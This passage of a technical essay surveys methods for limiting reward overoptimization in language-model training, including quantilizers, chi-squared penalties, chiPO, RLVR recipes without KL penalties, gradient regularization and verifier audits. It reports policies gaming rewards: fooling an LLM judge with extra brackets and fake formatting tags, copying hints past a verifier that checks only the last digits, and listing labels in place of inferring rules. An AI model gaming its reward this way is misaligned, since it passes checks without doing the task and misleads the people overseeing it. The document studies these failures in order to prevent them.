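| Limit on the policy | Largest gain in proxy reward | Highest probability of a one-in-a-billion event | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event |
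|---|---|---|---|
| No response more than 100 times as likely | 2.67 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| χ² of at most 99 | 2.75 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 percent |
| KL of at most 4.6 nats | 3.03 | 25 percent | 38 percent |

Every policy that meets the first limit also meets the second, and every policy that meets the second also meets the third. Moving from the KL limit to the strictest one reduces the gain in proxy reward by 12 percent and lowers the worst-case probability of the one-in-a-billion event by a factor of 2.5 million.

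The sacrifice is much larger when good behaviour is also rare, because none of the measures distinguishes rare good behaviour from rare exploits. If the one-in-a-million event is a correct proof of a hard theorem, a policy under the strictest limit can produce it in at most one of 10,000 attempts, while the KL limit allows it in up to 38 percent.

Best-of-n also caps the multiplier, because it makes no response more than n times as likely. Best-of-100 therefore has the same harm bound as the 0.01-quantilizer, but its gain is 2.51 instead of 2.67. Taylor proved that quantilizing gives the most proxy reward of any policy with a given cap. Taylor also proved that a policy that exceeds the cap for any response can't guarantee as little harm, because all the harm might come from the response whose probability rose most.

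In the earlier three-answer example, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 gives the good answer 99.7 percent of the time and makes the exploit 3.3 times as likely as under the reference policy. True utility is 1.98, compared with at most 0.79 under a KL penalty. With q = 0.001 the quantilizer always gives the exploit, so the developer still has to choose q well.

### Where quantilizers fail

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. If an agent picks from the top 10 percent of actions at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely as under the reference policy. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where typical actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Even if decisions are independent, a one-in-ten-million risk of harm in each gives an almost 10 percent chance of harm over a million decisions.

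In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) compares guarantees under different assumptions about what else the proxy may omit. If it omits only possible harms, quantilizing has the best guarantee. If it omits benefits of any size but only limited harms, either maximizing the proxy or imitating the demonstrations has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If omitted benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer may discard low-scoring actions with large hidden benefits.

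Carey tested quantilizers on three games, each with a flawed reward. One rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize that reward fell over. The quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat the maximizers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, when they imitated the top 1 percent of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball, the one game where the guarantee applied. Carey suggests this was because the agents had only a sample of demonstrations and reproduced the selected ones imperfectly.

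A comment on the forum post *when to use quantilization* applies the idea to teachers' pay. If the bonus depends only on passing a threshold, good teachers who care about real learning can pass without drilling for the test, while weak teachers will still drill. A reply points out that nothing guarantees this restraint, and that all teachers might exploit the measure as far as they can. A quantilizer limits the multiplier directly, so it does not depend on anyone's restraint. In this respect it is more like the workplace rules that Holmstrom and Milgrom treat as substitutes for incentives.

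### Reward hacking measured from a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the reference policy to define reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

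Reward hacking in this sense is a narrower category than overoptimization. In the three-answer example, true utility at β = 3 is just past its peak but still well above the reference policy's 0.595, so this is overoptimization without reward hacking. At β = 2, true utility has fallen to 0.53, which is below the reference policy's and therefore counts as reward hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward, with each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference policy:

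true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) )

They recommend maximizing the proxy minus σ_U·√(1 − ρ²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A more accurate proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty, just as a more accurate measure justifies a stronger bonus in the single-task incentive model.

A developer who knew ρ could also use the formula to test a policy after training, because a positive right-hand side proves that true reward has improved. The sharper formula of Liu and colleagues reaches zero at the same point, so it identifies the same policies as improvements. The test can miss real improvements. If proxy and true reward are jointly normal with ρ = 0.5, exponential tilting raises true reward without limit, but the right-hand side is no longer positive once proxy reward has risen by 0.74 standard deviations.

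### States visited and actions taken

The chi-squared divergence in this theorem compares how often two policies visit each state and take each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions the two policies would take in the same state. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent. Over many steps they can differ greatly, because small changes in action add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy looked similar at each step but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

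Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on actions cannot guarantee a minimum improvement in true reward. Comparing states is harder, because there is no simple formula for how often a policy visits each state. They estimate this frequency by training a second network to tell whether the trained policy or the reference policy produced a given state and action, and they subtract a penalty based on its output from the reward.

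They tested the penalties in five settings. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was shorter total commuting time. Cars trained on speed alone blocked a highway on-ramp, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramp waited indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomato watering |
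|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
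| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

In the glucose simulation, including states in the penalty mattered more than choosing between chi-squared and KL, and neither penalty on actions alone improved on the reference policy. The choice between chi-squared and KL mattered most in the tomato-watering game, a small grid world. In RLHF, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, so the result is weak evidence for changing the penalty in language models. In the pandemic simulation, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone.

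The table also shows that the chi-squared penalty on states and actions achieved only part of the possible improvement over the reference policy: 84 percent in traffic, 86 percent in glucose monitoring, and just 11 percent in the pandemic simulation. These figures use the best coefficient for each penalty, chosen with knowledge of true reward. A developer without that knowledge would have to guess it, though chi-squared and state-based penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients.

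A strict chi-squared limit may be impractical for long responses. The chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so a policy 10 nats from π₀ has a divergence of at least 22,000. A limit of 99 would exclude any policy more than 4.6 nats away, even if most of the change was harmless drift in style. In the first round of the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, gold scores stayed positive up to about 200 nats. Developers who use a penalty instead of a limit can make its coefficient very small. Laidlaw and colleagues tried much smaller coefficients for RLHF than for the other settings.

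### Chi-squared preference optimization

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound also explains why chi-squared suits learned rewards. Take c to be the size of the reward model's error. Its average under the new policy is then at most

√((1 + χ²)·E₀[X²])

If the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.1 under π₀ and χ² is 99, the average error under the new policy is at most 1. A KL budget gives no such limit, because the same mean squared error could come from one extremely rare response with an enormous error. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a training method on this inequality. (They define the divergence as half the quantity used here.)

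The method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces the implied reward β·log(π/π₀) with β·(π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)), which corresponds to penalizing chi-squared and KL divergence together. The KL term keeps every probability above zero, as the derivation requires. The chi-squared term makes π/π₀ for a high-reward response grow roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the largest ratio is about 11, compared with up to 22,000 for KL alone.

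Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example, described here for 1,000 comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth ½, half of the time. Two other answers each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. One is worth 1, and the other, like all remaining answers, is worth 0. About 14 percent of the time, neither rare answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then swap their values. If it does, a policy trained with the KL penalty at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare answer 96 percent of the time. With the combined penalty at the same β, the policy gives the safe answer more than 99 percent of the time.

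In this small example, a better choice of β fixes the problem with the KL policy, which gives the safe answer 94 percent of the time near β = 0.14. Huang and colleagues therefore use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β. Given enough data, χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the reference policy covers well. The guarantee does not extend to policies that rely on answers π₀ almost never gives, so the developer cannot count on χPO to find a rare excellent answer.

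The experiment compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

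At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise, so the extra caution neither helped nor hurt measurably. χPO is much less sensitive to poor settings. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β, where χPO's additional penalty keeps it much closer to π₀. A DPO run with a larger β would have been a fairer comparison for the lower rows.

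### Pessimism in best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty when a model generates responses, without retraining it. They first show why adjusting n is a poor way to control best-of-n. A larger n makes an excellent response more likely to appear in the sample, but the average reward error can also grow in proportion to √n. If ε is the reward model's typical error under π₀, best-of-n can fall short of a well-covered good policy by order ε^(2/3) even with the best n, while the best possible method falls short by order ε. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01.

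Their alternative draws a sample of responses and uses their scores to set a threshold. It then accepts a response with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, and rejects every response below it. A separate coefficient β controls caution, so more samples make the method more accurate without making it greedier. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as R/β, where R is the range of the reward, whereas the same procedure with a KL penalty can need exp(R/β). For β = 0.1 and R = 1, that is about ten samples compared with 22,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

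In tests with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, plain best-of-n with 8,192 samples and the weakest reward model lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6 percent relative to the untouched model, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9 percent. Across three sets of problems and four reward models, the cautious method scored higher in eight of twelve combinations, though many differences were within the noise. Plain best-of-n scored higher in the other four, all with the two largest reward models and by less than one percentage point. The researchers tuned β but not the number of samples for best-of-n, which favoured their method. They also suggest that tasks with right or wrong answers understate its benefit, because best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal on them.

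## Training on verifiable rewards with little or no KL penalty

Since 2025, many developers have stopped penalizing distance from a reference policy when they train reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They train these models mainly on verifiable rewards and argue that the penalty is less necessary with such rewards than with a learned reward model.

### Rewards from a fixed check

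A verifier is a program that computes a verifiable reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes several. The mathematics verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The code verifier runs a set of tests, and another verifier checks whether a response meets every constraint in the prompt, such as a word limit. A reward of 0 or 1 has a maximum, so it cannot be heavy-tailed, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

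Most recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. The policy generates a group of responses to each question, often 16. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all 16 pass, they all equal the average, and the question has no effect. The reward therefore has less effect as the policy learns to pass, whereas with a reward model a higher score may always be possible. GRPO originally included a KL penalty.

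### Recipes without the penalty

*DAPO*, published by ByteDance and Tsinghua University on 17 March 2025, drops the KL penalty, arguing that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. This argument explains why a penalty would hold back learning, but it doesn't show that training is safe without one. The recipe relies on the reward for safety, and the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. The researchers rewrote problems to have whole-number answers so that the verifier would misread fewer of them. The trained model scored 50 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30 percent for plain GRPO, but the paper credits this gain to changes other than dropping the penalty.

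Four days later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a more direct argument for removing the KL penalty in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses the reward model was trained on. A rule-based verifier is not trained on any policy's responses, so they see no need for the penalty. Removing it also saves the memory and computation that the reference model requires.

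*GLM-4.5* (August 2025) omits the penalty without giving a reason, though it stresses how precise the rewards are in mathematics, code and science. *Olmo 3* (December 2025) describes the omission as common practice and reports that it let the policy change more freely without leading to overoptimization or instability. *Olmo 3* also omits the penalty when training on chat prompts, where a language model grades the responses and the reward is therefore not a fixed check. *Aryabhata 2* (May 2026) omits it because the policy and a reference model did not fit together in the memory of two GPUs.

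### Recipes that keep the penalty or move the reference

Other developers still use a penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (July 2025) uses the same method as NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). It keeps the penalty to maintain variety in the responses, stabilize training and reduce overfitting to spurious rewards. As training went on, the penalty increasingly outweighed the reward and the policy learned less, so the developers periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training against a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps.

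Resetting the reference removes the limit on how far training can move the policy from its starting point. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (October 2026) shows that if training reaches the exact optimum before each reset, every round multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a policy that initially passes 1 percent of the time passes 60 percent of the time after five rounds and 99.6 percent after ten. Ten rounds at β = 1 reach the same optimum as one round at β = 0.1. Similarly, an employer who only forbids large departures from the previous year's habits allows any amount of change over enough years.

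*One Tool Is Enough* (December 2025) penalizes distance from the previous policy, which limits each step but not the total distance the policy moves. *Target Policy Optimization* (April 2026) uses a similar penalty in its GRPO baseline. Without it, errors increased during training when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task. In these two recipes, the penalty stabilizes training but does not hold the policy near π₀. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (September 2026) also keeps a KL term, so developers have not settled on one practice.

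### Limits on the speed of change

Training without a KL penalty has other restraints. PPO and GRPO clip each update, so the reward stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction from its value when the policy wrote the batch. *DAPO* sets the limits at 20 percent down and 28 percent up. Rising 28 percent per batch, a token with a probability of one in a million would need 54 batches to reach one half. *DAPO* also uses a learning rate of one millionth, so each update changes the network's parameters only slightly.

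These limits slow the policy's movement but don't cap it, so how far the policy moves in total depends on when training stops. They also apply to individual tokens, not whole responses. If each of 100 tokens becomes 20 percent more likely, the whole response becomes about 80 million times as likely.

### How far the policy moves

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning with no explicit KL penalty and a reward only for success. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For comparison, they trained the same models on example answers instead. Both methods could reach high accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while training on examples lowered them, most sharply for the model that learned mathematics.

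The policy's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much it forgot. This KL averages the log ratio under the original policy, whereas the usual penalty averages it under the policy being trained. A simple curve explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 percent in the language models. Reinforcement learning moved the policy less than training on examples did because the policy learned from its own responses. A policy trained to imitate only its own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, while one trained on good and bad answers from other sources forgot about as much as one trained on examples.

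Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward reaches the policy closest to π₀ among those that always pass. If the policy can represent any distribution, that policy keeps the passing responses in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from π₀ is log(1/p), where p is the original chance of passing. This is 2.3 nats if the model originally passes one time in ten, and 6.9 nats if it passes one time in a thousand.

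Ordinary gradient ascent can end at a different policy from the one closest to the reference in KL divergence. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with its own logit. The reference policy gives passing response A 20 percent of the time, passing response B 10 percent, and a failing response 70 percent. The closest policy with a given pass rate would keep the two-to-one ratio of A to B. Under gradient ascent, the logit of the more common passing response rises faster, so by the time the policy passes 98 percent of the time, it gives A 90 percent of the time and B only 8 percent. Its divergence from the reference is 1.28 nats, compared with 1.10 for the closest policy with the same pass rate. Two policies with similar KL divergences can therefore differ greatly in how often they give each passing response.

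### A penalty on the gradient

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from February 2026, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. A large gradient means that a small change to the policy would change its reward a lot. The researchers argue that this is often true of exploits, because a few odd brackets can raise a score without improving the answer. If true reward changes smoothly and two nearly identical responses get very different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong.

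To apply the penalty, they calculate the gradient, shift the parameters slightly along it and calculate the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to move toward flatter regions. This raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

One experiment compared a fixed check with a language-model judge on school mathematics problems. The judge had the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on new problems for models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

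| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed check, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the fixed check, the KL penalty lowered accuracy for the smaller model and made little difference for the larger one. With the judge, the larger model lost almost all its ability unless it was trained with a KL penalty. Policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge was given the right answer. These results support dropping the KL penalty when the reward comes from a fixed check and keeping some restraint when it comes from a judge.

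The gradient penalty did best in all four rows. In RLHF with a learned reward model, it also raised a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate to 59.2 percent, compared with 52.8 percent for the KL penalty, 49.2 percent for resetting the reference, and 44.2 percent for no penalty. On summaries of Reddit posts, however, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, and no fixed β matched them. According to the researchers, this is because long training between resets leads the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate.

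Even a fixed check can pull training toward the easier part of a job. The check in the table rewarded both a correct answer and the required format. Without a penalty, the smaller model optimized mainly for the format. With the gradient penalty, its formatting was slightly worse, but it gave more correct answers. On a harder set of problems, accuracy in the most difficult categories rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent without a penalty, then fell to 14.3 percent as training continued. With the gradient penalty, it reached 16.2 percent.

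The theory behind the method assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. The method could also favour an exploit that earns a high score across a broad region. The experiments used small models, so they don't show whether the advantage holds at the scale of the leading systems.

### Errors that a verifier accepts

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin had a small language model replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but their fixed verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint passed. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct responses, 30 percent copied hints and 40 percent failing responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed 99.4 percent of the time but was correct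 only 2.2 percent of the time.

Whether training improves correctness depends partly on how common the exploit is at the start. In simulations with simpler policies, correctness kept rising when exploits initially made up 10 percent of accepted responses, rose and then fell at 30 percent, and fell throughout at 50 percent.

In the three-response example, if A is an exploit and B is the correct answer, gradient ascent without a penalty raises correctness from 10 to 17 percent, then lowers it to 8 percent. The KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.2 has the same pass rate but keeps A and B at their original ratio, so 33 percent of responses are correct. If A is the correct answer instead, 90 percent of responses are correct without the penalty and 66 percent with it. The penalty therefore helps only when training without it would shift the ratio toward exploits.

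Moya and colleagues calculate that if exact gradient training starts at the reference policy, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial pass rate and β is the weight on the KL penalty. The probability of an exploit can then change by at most the square root of half that divergence. With p₀ = 0.6 and β = 1, the change is at most 45 percentage points. At β = 0.1, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it no longer limits the change.

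They also prove that no method using only the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers. Two tasks can have the same verifier even though the correct answers to one are the exploits of the other. Training produces identical records for both, so any change that removes exploits in one removes correct answers in the other. This limitation applies to both KL and gradient penalties, and in one of their simulations exploits increased despite a gradient penalty.

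This proof treats the reference policy as containing no information about which answers are correct, but a developer often knows more than that. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that if the reference policy came from careful human examples and rarely exploits the verifier, a strong enough KL penalty keeps exploits rare. The guarantee then comes from the quality of the examples.

The proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses to check whether they are actually correct. Training then pushes the policy away from the exploits the audits find, in a direction that doesn't change how fast the pass rate grows, so any reduction in exploits becomes an equal gain in correct answers. Auditing every accepted response raised correctness to 97.2 percent, and auditing a quarter of them still gave 95.2 percent. Partial audits probably work unusually well in this task because every exploit copies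 a hint, so catching some exploits teaches the policy to avoid the rest.

### Precise checks and complete checks

These recipes can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a strong incentive is justified because the measure has little noise, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's single-task formula. A program that compares two numbers makes few random mistakes, and the accuracy table also indicates that training on it needs no KL penalty. On the second reading, a precise check can still leave out much of what the designers want, and stronger training then rewards the model for neglecting what the check omits. Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task formula supports this reading, since even a perfectly accurate test of basic skills can call for a small bonus.

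The digit experiment also shows a weakness in Liu and colleagues' argument. The verifier's rule never changed, but its accuracy depended on the responses it judged. It was right about 70 percent of the time on the original mixture, because it passed the correct answers and rejected the failures, but only about 3 percent of the time on the trained policy's responses. A fixed rule avoids the errors a learned model makes on unfamiliar text, but the policy can still shift toward responses the rule misjudges.

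Such gaps also occur in ordinary tasks. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that checking only the final answer can reward guesses and made-up reasoning. Moya and colleagues cite a study in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The trained models often listed the label of each example instead, and the verifier accepted the lists.

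The second reading limits the first but doesn't refute it. A developer can reasonably train hard on a verifier that checks nearly everything the task requires, such as a known answer to an arithmetic problem. For code, a handful of tests may check much less of what the task requires, and the pass rate won't show how much they miss. The developer therefore needs to inspect accepted responses by hand before removing the KL penalty, and to keep inspecting them as the policy changes.
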